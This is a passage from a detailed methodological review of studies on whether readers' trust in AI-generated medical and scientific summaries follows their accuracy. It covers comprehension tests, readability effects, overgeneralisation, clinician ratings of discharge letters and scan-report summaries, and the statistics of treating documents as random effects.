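The comprehension margin was equivalent to three of the 30 questions, and the AI-assisted summaries met it easily. On the last measure a higher score is worse, so the upper limit of the interval is the one that must stay within the margin. The AI-assisted texts were slightly easier on average, but each group had only three texts, and the interval was too wide to rule out that the AI-assisted texts were more than one grade harder.

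HIET-1's margin for non-inferior trust was generous. In the second experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, online workers trusted texts with six altered medical details only 0.20 points less than correct ones, and the confidence interval for that gap probably ended at about 0.3. Their trust in the faulty texts would have counted as non-inferior under HIET-1's margin. However, the HIET-1 result is much tighter than the margin required, so it is good evidence that readers trusted the two sets of summaries about equally.

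### Trust without errors to track

Checks before the trial found numerical errors, and the team corrected them. All the summaries that participants read then met the trial's standards for quality and safety, so accuracy, as the trial measured it, did not vary.

The trial therefore could not measure discrimination, and a correlation runs into the same problem:

*r* = covariance of trust and accuracy / (*s*<sub>trust</sub> × *s*<sub>accuracy</sub>)

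If every summary has the same accuracy grade, the standard deviation of the grades, *s*<sub>accuracy</sub>, is zero, and so is the covariance. The formula then gives 0/0, which is undefined. The result therefore can't show whether readers would have noticed every wrong number or none. The next section discusses a separate limitation, the use of only three reviews.

The average trust score also doesn't show whether trust tracks accuracy. The human-written summaries met every standard but scored 3.91 for trust, below the expected 4.5. Ahmed and colleagues' faulty texts scored about 4.1, though on a different scale.

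A third group could have read the uncorrected drafts and learned about the errors afterwards. Lower trust in that group would have been evidence that readers respond to accuracy. The ISRCTN registry lists a follow-up trial with podcasts, in which experts again review each AI-assisted script before anyone hears it.

Devane and colleagues tested a way of producing summaries and were not trying to answer this question. An organisation deciding whether its staff may draft with ChatGPT needs to compare the finished summaries. They conclude that AI-assisted summaries with human oversight are no worse for comprehension, and that the errors they had to correct confirm the need for oversight. They also say that further research must establish whether the process saves time. The trial supports these conclusions, but it does not support trusting a summary straight from a chatbot, because nobody has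 corrected its numbers.

### Summaries that nobody corrected

Early studies suggest how much the corrections can matter. For *The use of a large language model to create plain language summaries* (2024), Ovelman, Kugley and colleagues had Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, summarise ten reviews of medical evidence. According to a preprint of the study, three summaries reported the results accurately, four had minor errors, and three had a major error, the wrong total number of participants. Current models are much better, so these results are not an estimate of their error rate.

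Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025), in *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, compared 18 summaries by GPT-4o with the published human-written versions and deliberately left any errors uncorrected. The 13 assessors gave the AI summaries median scores of 10 out of 10 for readability and 9 for information, while the human-written summaries scored 8 on both. They considered 64% of the AI summaries good enough to submit with the review, compared with 36% of the human-written ones.

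Accuracy may have varied in this study, but no one counted the errors. A ten-item checklist covered matters such as the title, the style and whether the summary described the limits of the evidence, but not whether the numbers matched the review. The study therefore could not compare ratings with accuracy. Neither could HIET-1, which measured accuracy but had removed the errors. Two of the assessors in this study, who provided half of the ratings, were also its co-authors, though they didn't know who had written each text.

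*Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people understood uncorrected summaries. The researchers took 50 biomedical abstracts that already had human-written plain-language summaries and had GPT-4 write six more summaries of each, with different instructions. The 150 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, had no medical training. For each summary, they answered three multiple-choice questions and rated how simple and coherent the text was. They later saw the summary beside the abstract and rated how faithful and informative the summary was.

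Participants gave the AI and human-written versions similar ratings. No AI version scored significantly higher on any quality, and only one scored significantly lower, on a single quality. But participants answered significantly more questions correctly after reading the human-written versions, a difference that ratings alone would have missed.

The finding has some weaknesses. Another AI model, Llama 3, wrote the questions, and the paper doesn't specify which text Llama 3 worked from. If it used the human-written summaries, those summaries would have had an advantage. The paper's discussion states that readers remembered more from the human-written versions, but the results show no significant difference in recall. The comparison also included participants who had failed attention checks, which probably made real differences harder to detect.

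Ratings were weakly related to comprehension. When a participant rated a summary one standard deviation higher for faithfulness, their share of correct answers was 4 percentage points higher on average. With three questions per summary, that is about one extra correct answer for every eight summaries. The width of the confidence interval implies a correlation of roughly 0.12, so the ratings would account for 1% to 2% of the variation in comprehension. QAEval, an automated score that tests whether a program can find the answers to set questions in a summary, predicted comprehension equally well.

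People's judgements of their own expertise were misleading. Of those who called themselves experts on a topic, 21% answered all three questions correctly, compared with 53% of those who had never encountered it. The self-described experts tended to spend less time on the task. The study had excluded anyone with medical training or advanced biology courses.

### Perceived and verified faithfulness

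*RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *perceived faithfulness*, how well readers think a summary matches its source, from *verified faithfulness*, how well it actually matches. Fifty people without medical training each read three expert-written summaries of Cochrane reviews. They then discussed three other reviews with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and received a personalised summary of each. They rated the expert-written summaries 4.05 out of 5 for faithfulness and the personalised ones 4.28.

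To measure verified faithfulness, the researchers had five models write summaries with and without information about the reader. Software split each summary into claims. GPT-5.2 then checked the claims that restated the source abstract, giving each one 1 point if the abstract fully supported it, half a point for partial support and 0 for none. It scored added explanations the same way, but against five excerpts from PubMed, a database of medical research. The table shows the average scores for summaries written by GPT-5.2.

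| | Without information about the reader | With it (range over six methods) |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that restate the abstract | 0.976 | 0.923 to 0.952 |
| Added explanations | 0.642 | 0.488 to 0.537 |

Both scores were lower with every method of personalisation, for all five models. Personalisation made AI summaries less faithful by the researchers' measure, but readers considered the personalised summaries more faithful than the expert-written ones.

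These results suggest that perceived and verified faithfulness can move in opposite directions, but they don't prove it, because the ratings and the verified scores come from different texts. The verified scores are for summaries written for a comparison of models, and the expert-written summaries have no verified score. If the researchers had scored the 150 personalised summaries that participants read, they could have checked whether the less faithful ones received lower ratings.

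The verified scores also depend on an AI judge, GPT-5.2, whose own output was among the work it scored. In a check of 77 claims, the judge agreed with the majority of three medical annotators 91% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another. A true explanation scores 0 if none of the five excerpts supports it, so a score of 0.5 for added explanations doesn't mean that half of them were false.

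Participants' quality ratings had almost no correlation with their comprehension scores (at most 0.08 in either direction). With 50 people, a true correlation as high as 0.35 is still plausible, so this result is consistent with the weak relationship Guo and colleagues found.

Of the 83 people who completed the first stage, which consisted of one expert-written summary, 68 completed the second and 50 completed the third, which introduced the chatbot. Dropout can't explain why the remaining 50 rated the personalised summaries higher, because each of them rated both kinds. But it makes the personalised summaries' average of 4.28 a poor guide to how other readers would rate them, since people who stay for six summaries probably like them more than people who leave. If the 33 who left had given the personalised summaries an average of 3.5, the average for all 83 would have been 3.97.

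### Ease of reading

AI summaries may get high ratings because they are easy to read. Psychologists call the ease of taking in information *processing fluency*, and people tend to view fluent text more favourably. *From complexity to clarity* (Markowitz, 2024) tested this with summaries from *PNAS*, a scientific journal that asks researchers to describe the significance of their work for readers outside their field. GPT-4 wrote simpler versions from the papers' abstracts.

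In the first experiment, 274 people each read three summaries and rated the scientist who had supposedly written each one. They rated the scientists' trustworthiness at 4.70 out of 7 after the simple versions and 4.42 after the complex ones. They also found the scientists behind the simple versions more credible but slightly less intelligent. In the second experiment, with 250 new participants, the trustworthiness ratings were closer, at 4.71 for the simple versions and 4.64 for the complex ones, and the difference could have been due to chance.

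The number of texts may explain the change. The first experiment used the five pairs in which the two versions differed most in their share of common words, and the second used the top 20, so the average difference was smaller in the second. The first result shows the effect of an extreme difference in wording. Markowitz also told participants to base their judgements on "how the summary is written", which directed their attention to style. Participants rated the scientists, not the accuracy of the summaries, and nobody checked whether the summaries were accurate.

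Other studies offer little support for a large effect. In HIET-1, the AI-assisted summaries scored 63 on a 100-point scale of reading ease and the human-written ones scored 50, yet the difference in trust was probably less than 0.2 points. Guo and colleagues' AI versions were easier to read according to three standard formulas, but readers did not find them significantly simpler. The versions GPT-4 wrote when told to be simple received the lowest simplicity ratings.

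Readers can have good reason to prefer a clear text, because someone who understands a summary is better able to notice a contradiction or ask a doctor about it. Markowitz's participants understood the simple versions better on his combined measure. However, an inaccurate summary can be just as clear, or as long, as an accurate one.

### Who readers think wrote the text

Readers mostly can't recognise AI writing. If they could, they might adjust their trust to what they know about AI. HIET-1 asked participants whether a human expert or an AI system with expert review had written the summaries, with "not sure" as a third option. They attributed 56.3% of the AI-assisted summaries to AI, but also 55.4% of the human-written ones, so their guesses barely distinguished the two.

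Readers sometimes attribute AI text to people more often than they do text that people wrote. Ágústsdóttir and colleagues' assessors thought people had written 57% of the AI summaries, compared with 38% of the human-written ones. Markowitz's participants also thought the simple AI versions were more likely to have been written by people. In both studies the AI text was easier to read, and readers may associate difficult prose with machines.

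In *LLM or Human?*, 69 people with a background in technology or machine learning judged abstracts of research papers. Each abstract was the original, the original edited by a small Llama model, or a new one the model had written from the full paper. About half the participants knew which kind they were reading. The rest had to guess, and were right in 35 of 98 cases (36%), compared with 33% expected by chance. The table shows average trust on a scale from −2 to 2.

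| Abstract | Readers who had to guess | Readers who knew |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Human-written | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Human-written, AI-edited | 0.28 | 0.83 |

The average trust rating for AI-written abstracts was only 0.03 points higher with disclosure. The paper nevertheless concludes that disclosure raised trust in these abstracts, because their average was significantly above zero only among readers who knew who had written them. Nearly all of the increase in trust was for abstracts that people had written at least in part. Disclosure may have reassured readers when it revealed a human author and had little effect otherwise, but each average rests on only about 35 ratings.

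The results for the AI-edited abstracts suggest that clarity does not always create trust. Readers who had to guess how the abstracts had been produced rated the AI-edited ones at least as clear as the others but trusted them least. When readers saw all three versions of an abstract together, they chose the AI-edited one 45% of the time. Readers who knew how it had been produced were the main reason for that share.

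The study also found no significant relationship between trust and who readers thought had written the abstracts. However, readers guessed only ten times that an abstract was entirely AI-written, which is too few to show whether that belief matters. The study measured readers' perceptions, not whether the AI versions matched the papers. Removing a necessary qualification can make an abstract clearer but less accurate.

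### Overgeneralisation

Some errors make a text easier to read. Take the imaginary back pain trial from the first section. An accurate sentence would be "In adults under fifty, the drug reduced back pain after four weeks, but the benefit had gone by week twelve." An overgeneralised version is "The drug relieves back pain." The Flesch-Kincaid formula, which HIET-1 used, estimates the school grade a reader needs:

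grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

The accurate sentence has 20 words and 27 syllables, which gives a grade of 8.1. The overgeneralised one has 5 words and 6 syllables, which gives a grade of 0.5. Removing qualifications leaves readers with less to question, and the example shows why it also improves a readability score, although the formula is meant for longer passages.

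Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often AI summaries overgeneralize research findings. They analysed almost 5,000 summaries of abstracts and articles, produced by ten models. The models drew inaccurate conclusions in up to 73% of cases, according to Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, though this figure is the upper end of the range and not the average.

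Peters and Chin-Yee found an odds ratio of 4.85 for broad generalisations in AI summaries compared with human-written ones. Odds differ from probabilities, so this does not mean that AI summaries were "nearly five times more likely" to overgeneralise, as is often reported. If 20% of the human-written summaries overgeneralised, their odds would be 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of 1.21 for the AI summaries, which is a probability of 55%. That would make them 2.7 times as likely to overgeneralise, which is still a large difference. PsyPost's *AI chatbots often misrepresent scientific studies and newer models may be worse* notes that the human-written summaries may not resemble those written for the general public, and that the study used few prompts and mostly medical texts.

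Peters told Healthcare in Europe that the study found asking ChatGPT to avoid inaccuracies made its summaries less reliable, though people may expect the opposite. Newer models also tended to overgeneralise more than older ones. All ten models are now old, so neither result necessarily holds for current systems.

GPT-5.2's score of 0.976 in Chan and colleagues' study is more recent evidence, though it reflects every kind of unsupported claim, not only overgeneralisation. If a summary restated 20 claims from its source, that score would mean a loss of about half a point, or one partly supported claim per summary, which could be a minor detail or the main conclusion.

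Peters and Chin-Yee did not ask readers how much they trusted the summaries, so it is unproven that overgeneralisation raises trust. It is plausible, because overgeneralising produces shorter, more confident sentences. In *FactPICO* (2024), an evaluation of AI summaries of medical trials, GPT-4 and Llama 2 wrote simpler summaries than Alpaca, an older and weaker model, but also added more false information.

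Readers may also disagree about what a general sentence means. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025), in *Generics in science communication*, studied sentences such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events", which don't say how many people benefit. They found that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret such sentences differently. A scientist who checks a summary may therefore approve a sentence that a patient interprets as a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

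### Comprehension tests as an alternative to ratings

Guo and colleagues recommend testing readers' comprehension as a standard part of evaluating summaries. Comprehension scores vary across studies as much as ratings do, partly because the studies compared AI summaries with different kinds of human writing.

| Study | AI text | Ratings compared with human-written text | Comprehension compared with human-written text | Errors in the AI text participants read |
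|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devane and colleagues | ChatGPT drafts that experts had checked | Same trust | Same | Corrected beforehand |
| Guo and colleagues | GPT-4, uncorrected | Similar | Worse | Not counted |
| Chan and colleagues | GPT-5.2, after a conversation | Higher | Better | Not counted |
| Markowitz | GPT-4, uncorrected | Trust higher in one experiment of two | Better | Not counted |
| Ágústsdóttir and colleagues | GPT-4o, uncorrected | Higher | Not tested | Not counted |

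The two favourable comprehension results are not clear-cut. Chan and colleagues' participants scored 9.83 out of 12 with the personalised summaries and 9.03 with the expert-written ones, but they always read the personalised ones last, after asking a chatbot about the research. Markowitz found an advantage in participants' own summaries, which two OpenAI models graded, but no significant difference on the multiple-choice questions.

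A comprehension test can detect errors in a summary only if its answer key is based on the original research. Suppose a review covers 4,000 patients but the summary gives the number as 400. A reader who understood the summary will answer "400". If the researchers wrote the key from the summary, that answer counts as correct, and the test measures only how well the text communicates. If they wrote it from the review, the answer counts as wrong, because the test now measures accuracy as well. A low score could then mean that the summary is unclear or that it is inaccurate, so researchers still need a separate accuracy check.

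Comprehension tests can reveal misunderstandings that don't come from any single false sentence. In Chan and colleagues' study, one participant asked the chatbot about programmes to improve diet and exercise in childcare. The chatbot described what such programmes usually include, and the participant then chose answers that contradicted the review's conclusion that the programmes had little or no effect. Another participant read in a chatbot's reply that a cough medicine was recommended for children over two. When later asked which age group the safety concerns applied to, the participant chose the older children instead of those under two.

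A test can only detect misunderstandings that its questions cover. For each review, HIET-1 had three questions on the main results and two on the limitations and certainty of the evidence, where overgeneralisation would be most likely to show. Guo and colleagues asked three questions in total, on a study's motivation, methods and results, so a summary could have left out every side effect without lowering the score.

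Questions can also be too easy to show that one summary is better than another. Both groups in HIET-1 averaged about 89%, the score expected from someone who knows 85% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options. Replacing the questions with experts' overall impressions would create a different problem, because experts can disagree. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, a study of cancer research, experts ranked 300 summaries of 100 documents by relevance, and their agreement was barely above chance (kappa = 0.11).

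## Ratings of summaries of simulated and real medical records

In three studies, researchers asked doctors or patients to rate AI summaries of medical documents. One team used invented patient records, and the other two used real documents. None of the studies shows whether people trusted accurate summaries more than inaccurate ones. In one, the researchers didn't ask the raters about trust. In another, the raters couldn't see the records. In the third, patients read only two AI summaries, which clinicians had already reviewed.

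### The raters and the documents

For *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025), seven general practitioners (GPs) in England invented 70 patient records. Each record listed conditions and repeat prescriptions, followed by notes on ten consultations. GPT-4 and one of the GPs each summarised every record in roughly 100 words for a doctor about to see the patient. Three GPs who had neither written nor summarised that record then rated both summaries. All seven GPs co-authored the study.

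Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, compared pairs of discharge letters about 292 real stays in a Dutch hospital. Hospital doctors write these letters to tell a patient's other doctors what happened and what should happen next. A physician wrote one letter in each pair, and a tool in the hospital's record system used GPT-4o to write the other from the notes. Eight clinicians rated the letters, two for each pair, without being told which one was AI-generated.

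*Enhancing Patient Understanding of Perianal Fistula MRI Findings Using ChatGPT* (Anand, Ghersin et al., 2025) studied 61 patients with a fistula, an abnormal tunnel near the anus. Each patient read a radiologist's report of a scan and a plain-language version by GPT-4o. The report described a simple case for 31 patients and a complex one for 30, so the patients rated only two AI summaries in total. Clinicians separately checked 250 AI summaries of such reports.

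| | Shemtob and colleagues | Mehri and colleagues | Anand and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 70 simulated GP records | 292 real hospital stays | 2 scan reports for patients, 250 for clinicians |
| Raters | 7 GPs, three per summary | 8 clinicians, two per letter | 61 patients, one report each |
| Who checked accuracy | The same GPs, with the record | The same clinicians, without the record | Clinicians, with the original report |
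| Errors found in AI text | 11 inaccuracies in 70 summaries | No invented information | Invented content in 29 of 250 summaries |
| Question closest to trust | Would accept without edits (agreement scale) | Would trust for routine use (yes or no) | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) |
| Result for AI text against human-written text | Accepted more often | Trusted by both raters in 85.3% of cases against 95.5% | 4.23 against 4.06 (simple case), 4.13 against 3.97 (complex case) |

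### Accuracy checks with and without the record

Shemtob and colleagues' GPs, who had the full record, found 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries and 12 in the human-written ones. In one case, GPT-4 wrote that a doctor had increased a patient's diabetes medication because the condition was getting worse. According to the record, the doctor increased the dose because the patient tolerated the drug, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test that would show whether the diabetes was under control. The invented explanation is medically sensible, so a doctor who read only the summary would have had no reason to question it.

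The Dutch reviewers would probably have missed an error like that, because they rated the "correctness" of each letter from 1 to 5 without seeing the patient's record. They could notice a medical absurdity or a contradiction within a letter. If the two letters about a stay disagreed, they could notice that too, but they couldn't tell which one was right. So although nobody spotted invented information in 292 AI letters, this is weak evidence that there was none.

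The finding that correctness was equivalent in 97.6% of pairs has the same limitation. The reviewers found the two letters about equally believable, but that doesn't show the letters were equally accurate. The reviewers also agreed closely with one another about correctness (0.93 on Gwet's AC2, which, like kappa, allows for chance agreement), but they would also agree if none of them could see an error.

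Mehri and colleagues point out that a GP who receives a discharge letter usually can't look at the hospital record either. It therefore makes sense to measure trust without the record, since that matches the conditions in which doctors decide whether to rely on a letter. Measuring accuracy would have required someone else to compare the same letters with the records.

The paper also gives two figures for correctness that seem to conflict. It reports that 0.3% of AI letters scored lower than the physician's letter, but also that 98.3% scored the same or higher, which would mean 1.7% scored lower. The 0.3% probably includes only gaps of three points or more. If so, the AI letter scored clearly lower in five pairs, and at least three points lower in one of them.

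The clinicians in the fistula study compared the AI summaries with the original reports and found invented content in 11.6% of the summaries, typically a wrong position for the fistula, which radiologists describe as if on a clock face. In 2.4% of cases, they thought the error could do mild harm, such as worrying or confusing a patient. They still rated their confidence in the summaries at 4.68 out of 5 on average. That average is consistent with a score of 4.8 for the 221 summaries without invented content and about 3.8 for the 29 with it, which would mean that confidence followed accuracy quite well, but it is equally consistent with a score of 4.68 for both groups. Separate averages would have directly tested whether the experts had more confidence in the accurate summaries.

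In an earlier pilot, *AI-Generated Patient-Friendly MRI Fistula Summaries* (Anand, Ghersin and colleagues, 2025), two clinicians checked the summaries of six reports and found no invented content. If 11.6% of summaries contain invented content, there is still a 48% chance (0.884⁶) of finding none in six. The instructions to the model also changed between the two studies, and Anand and colleagues think that asking for clock-face positions caused more errors.

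Even the pilot's published example contains a doubtful sentence. The radiologist noted small hernias in the groin and added that this region was "not well visualised on the previous examination". In the AI version, the hernias "were not visible in the last scan". A patient could easily conclude that the hernias were new, although the radiologist said only that the earlier images were too poor to tell.

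### What the ratings followed

In the Dutch study, the reviewers answered the question "Would you trust this discharge summary for routine clinical use?" Both reviewers said yes to the physician's letter in 279 cases and to the AI letter in 249. Of their individual answers, 97.8% were yes for the physicians' letters and 91.1% for the AI letters, so they rejected AI letters four times as often (52 answers against 13). Correctness can't explain much of this difference, because both kinds of letter had nearly the same correctness scores.

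Mehri and colleagues suggest that reviewers recognised the style of AI writing and trusted it less, but missing information may be a simpler explanation. The AI letters scored lower for completeness in about 24 pairs, and 20 of them scored 2 or less out of 5. Half of those 20 did not adequately describe the course of the illness, and nearly half lacked details of the plan for further care. Reviewers could often have noticed these omissions because the physician's letter about the same patient included the missing information. A doctor who sees that a letter has no treatment plan has good reason not to trust it for routine use. If reviewers trusted the AI letters less for this reason, their trust tracked one part of accuracy, the absence of misleading omissions. The published totals don't show whether the 43 AI letters that at least one reviewer rejected were also the incomplete ones.

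One or two reviewers could also account for the difference. If the eight reviewers shared the work equally, each read 73 pairs. Of the 43 AI letters that lacked full trust, 34 were rejected by only one of their two reviewers. A single reviewer who disliked the style of the AI letters could have made all 34 of those rejections. Results for each reviewer would show whether this happened.

The GPs in the simulated study could tell whether a human or an AI had written a summary about 90% of the time. They scored the AI summaries slightly lower overall (7.00 out of 10, against 7.39), although they had found about as many inaccuracies in each kind. Yet they were more willing to accept the AI summaries without edits. Because the GPs favoured human summaries on one question and AI summaries on the other, neither answer is a safe substitute for accuracy. Wordiness may have lowered the AI summaries'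 overall score. Raters agreed that a human-written summary contained nothing superfluous 91.9% of the time, but only 40.5% of the time for an AI summary.

Patients in the fistula study also often recognised the AI version (74% for the simple case and 62% for the complex one), but their average trust was about 0.17 points higher for the AI version in both cases. Anand and colleagues describe trust as equivalent, but groups of about 30 are too small to establish that. The 95% confidence intervals for the difference, calculated from the published test statistics, run from about −0.3 to 0.6 for the simple case and −0.2 to 0.5 for the complex one, so patients may have trusted the AI version half a point more.

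For the complex case, patients rated the AI version 1.80 points higher for readability and 1.43 points higher for usefulness, but only 0.17 points higher for trust. This is further evidence that people don't automatically trust whatever is easy to read. Patients may have trusted both texts because they assumed that a hospital vouched for them. They had the original report for comparison, but few could have used it to check whether a tunnel was at six or seven o'clock. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that trust would probably have fallen if patients had recognised errors.

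### What simulated records leave out

A simulated record is usually shorter than a real one. In Shemtob and colleagues' study, GPs needed a median of seven minutes to read the ten consultations and the lists that came before them. A real patient may have decades of consultations, hospital letters and test results. A longer record is harder to summarize and to check, so the AI may make more mistakes and raters may miss more of them. If so, ratings can stay the same while accuracy falls, and a study with short records would make ratings look like a better guide to accuracy than they are in practice.

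Real records also contain contradictions. A hospital may stop a drug that remains on the GP's list of repeat prescriptions, or one note may list an allergy and another "no known allergies". Someone inventing a record has a single story in mind, so contradictions rarely arise unless the writer plans them. Doctors also often paste old text into new entries, so a problem that ended years ago can appear in every recent note, and a summariser may present it as current. Someone inventing a record has little reason to paste in old text.

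Missing data causes a different problem. A real record may lack a test result because another hospital holds it, and a good summary would make clear that the result is unknown. A summary can therefore match a real record perfectly and still be wrong about the patient. This cannot happen with a simulated patient, who does not exist outside the record.

Simulated patients also can't be harmed, so a GP who rates a summary of their records risks nothing by trusting it. Lee and See's definition of trust, however, concerns situations in which a person is vulnerable. A doctor who would be responsible for a wrong dose might read more carefully or ask for more evidence.

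All three studies measured trust when nothing depended on it, even when the documents were real. The Dutch reviewers judged AI letters that were not used in anyone's care. The fistula patients read a report about someone else's case, and Anand and colleagues suggest giving patients their own reports in future.

### Whether simulated records made the AI look better

Raters in the simulated study found an inaccuracy in up to 16% of the AI summaries (11 of 70), compared with invented content in 11.6% of the fistula summaries and none in the Dutch letters. If simulated records make AI systems look more accurate, the simulated study should have found the fewest errors. But these rates depend more on how each study checked for errors than on the documents. Shemtob and colleagues counted every kind of inaccuracy and had three people with the full record look at each summary, while the Dutch reviewers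 had no record to check against.

The results on omissions better fit the worry that AI misses information in long, messy records even if it summarizes short, tidy ones well. With the simulated records, the AI summaries were less likely than the GPs' summaries to leave out important information. With the real hospital stays, the AI letters were less complete than the physicians' letters.

There are other explanations, however. Shemtob and colleagues asked both the GPs and the AI for about 100 words, while in the Dutch study the physicians averaged 204 words and the AI tool 124, so the physicians had more room for detail. The AI tool received laboratory results and scan findings only if a doctor had mentioned them in the notes. The physicians may also have remembered the patients, whereas the GPs summarised records they had never seen. The two studies also used different models.

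The worry therefore remains plausible but untested. To test it, researchers would need to have the same system summarise simulated and real records, and the same raters check both sets of summaries against their source records. Shemtob and colleagues call for their study to be repeated with real records in a secure computing environment.

### Reasons for inventing records

Researchers simulate medical records mainly to protect patients' privacy. Shemtob and colleagues did so because they did not want to send confidential patient data to ChatGPT, an outside service. The Dutch researchers could use real records because the model ran inside the hospital's record system under existing contracts, an arrangement many research groups don't have.

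Simulated records can also be published. Shemtob and colleagues put all 70 of theirs online, so anyone can compare a new system's summaries with the same sources. The Dutch team can't share its letters, so outsiders can't repeat its ratings or carry out the missing accuracy check. For research on whether trust follows accuracy, being able to share the records may matter more than their realism.

Another advantage of a simulated record is that whoever writes it can list, before anyone summarises it, the facts a good summary must contain and the mistakes a careless reader might make. With a real record, experts have to work out afterwards what mattered, and they may disagree. Shemtob and colleagues made little use of this advantage, since their raters judged each summary against the whole record.

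Researchers can also control how difficult simulated records are. They can write an easy and a hard version of the same case, or add one contradiction and see whether the summary handles it. They can include rare but dangerous drug combinations that might not turn up in a week of real discharges. Shemtob and colleagues used this control to make their sample representative, matching the invented patients to national figures on age, sex and common illnesses. They also had several doctors write the records and left the spelling mistakes in.

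Researchers can add most of the features that simulated records lack if they know about them. For example, they can make a record long, include copied notes and leave out a crucial result. Problems that nobody has thought of are harder to simulate, which is a good reason to follow a study of simulated records with a study of real ones.

### Why documents are a sample too

Two scan reports can't represent all the documents a system might summarise, just as eight participants can't represent all users. Some documents are harder to summarise than others, so the average rating depends on which ones the researchers chose.

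Suppose that every rater scores every document. Each score is then the sum of four parts: the overall average, an amount by which this document tends to score higher or lower than others, an amount by which this rater tends to be generous or strict, and a remainder for everything else. The *variance* of each part measures how widely it is spread. Averaging *n* independent values divides their variance by *n*. With *D* documents and *R* raters, the average score contains *D* document effects, *R* rater effects and *D* × *R* remainders, so

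variance of the mean rating = document variance / *D* + rater variance / *R* + residual variance / (*D* × *R*)

The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the study's average and the average for all documents and all raters.

If 500 raters each rate the same two documents, with a document variance of 0.25, a rater variance of 0.25 and a residual variance of 0.5, the variance of the mean is 0.25/2 + 0.25/500 + 0.5/1,000, or 0.126, and the standard error is about 0.35. An analyst who treats the 1,000 ratings as independent would divide the total variance of 1 by 1,000 and get a standard error of about 0.03, roughly one eleventh of the correct value. If the average trust score were 4.2 out of 5, the analyst would report a 95% confidence interval of 4.14 to 4.26 instead of 3.5 to 4.9.

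Adding raters would hardly reduce the standard error. With 5,000 raters it would still be about 0.35, because almost all of it comes from having only two documents. The extra raters would only make the average for those two documents more precise.

The formula also works when raters split the documents equally, but the last term is then divided by the total number of ratings. The table applies the formula to the three medical studies, using the same invented variances rather than estimates from the studies, which used different scales.

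| Study | AI texts | Raters | Ratings of AI texts | Standard error if ratings were independent | Standard error from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shemtob and colleagues | 70 | 7 | 210 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Mehri and colleagues | 292 | 8 | 584 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Anand and colleagues (patients) | 2 | 61 | 61 | 0.13 | 0.37 |

In the fistula study, nearly all of the uncertainty comes from having only two documents. In the other two studies, it comes mostly from having only seven or eight raters, so having 292 letters does not make up for having so few raters.

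Having many documents also doesn't guarantee that they are varied. Only seven people, each with their own habits, wrote the 70 simulated records. Of the 1,065 patients who left the Dutch hospital that week, only 300 had a finalised physician's letter that the researchers could consider. If doctors finish the letters for simple stays first, the sample was easier to summarise than the hospital's usual records.

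Comparing two versions of the same document removes part of the problem, because a difficult scan report may lower the ratings of the original and the AI version equally, leaving the difference between them unchanged. But that difference can still vary from one document to the next. HIET-1, the trial of plain-language summaries, used only three reviews. Suppose that its confidence interval for the difference in trust, −0.04 to 0.18, reflects only the variation between participants, and that the true difference varies between reviews with a standard deviation of 0.2. Accounting for the variation between reviews would then widen the interval to about −0.18 to 0.32. This is still well within the trial's margin of 0.5, so its conclusion about trust would hold.

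The variance in trust between documents may also be smaller than 0.25. The two AI versions of the fistula reports received almost the same trust score, 4.23 and 4.13. If the variance were 0.25, two scores would be that close only about one time in ten. Accuracy could still vary substantially, because patients who can't see errors may give every summary about the same score. A few documents would then be enough to estimate average trust, but not to find out whether trust follows accuracy.

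### Clark's fallacy and the objections to it

The argument about documents was first made about words in the 1960s, when the psychologist Edmund Coleman complained that many experiments on language had little point if their conclusions applied only to the words they used. Herbert Clark made the argument famous in 1973 as the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". A researcher treats words as a *fixed effect* by analysing the data as if no other words existed, and as a *random effect* by treating them as a sample from a larger set. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) illustrates the mistake with an imaginary brain-scanning study in which a region responds more to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak", and the researchers conclude that it responds more to nouns than to verbs.

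Judd, Westfall and Kenny extended the argument to faces, names and other materials in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012). They recommended *mixed models*, which estimate the variation between participants and between materials at the same time. In *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (2017), they worked out how the numbers of participants and materials affect the chance of detecting a difference between conditions. If the number of materials is small and fixed, that chance can stay well below 100% however many participants take part. They cite a review of one research field in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 targets for them to judge.

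Ignoring variation between materials can produce many false findings. Researchers normally accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found by simulation that the real risk can be at least ten times the intended one in extreme cases. Having many participants makes this worse. In simulations by Westfall and colleagues with moderate variation between materials, accounting for that variation reduced the apparent strength of the evidence by 17% with 16 participants and 64 materials, and by 67% with 64 participants and 16 materials. Studies of AI summaries often resemble the second case, because recruiting another hundred readers online is easier than preparing and checking another hundred summaries.

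*How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (Raaijmakers and colleagues, 1999) argues that the remedy is often unnecessary, because the ordinary analysis by participants is correct when researchers have matched the materials across conditions or rotated them between groups. The materials in the fistula study are matched, since each AI version has the same source as the original report. Matching removes differences in general difficulty, but in Judd and colleagues' formulas, even rotated designs keep a term for how much the effect varies between materials. The ordinary analysis is therefore safe only if that variation is small enough to ignore. For AI summaries it probably isn't, because a model may summarise one record perfectly and leave out the main diagnosis in the next.

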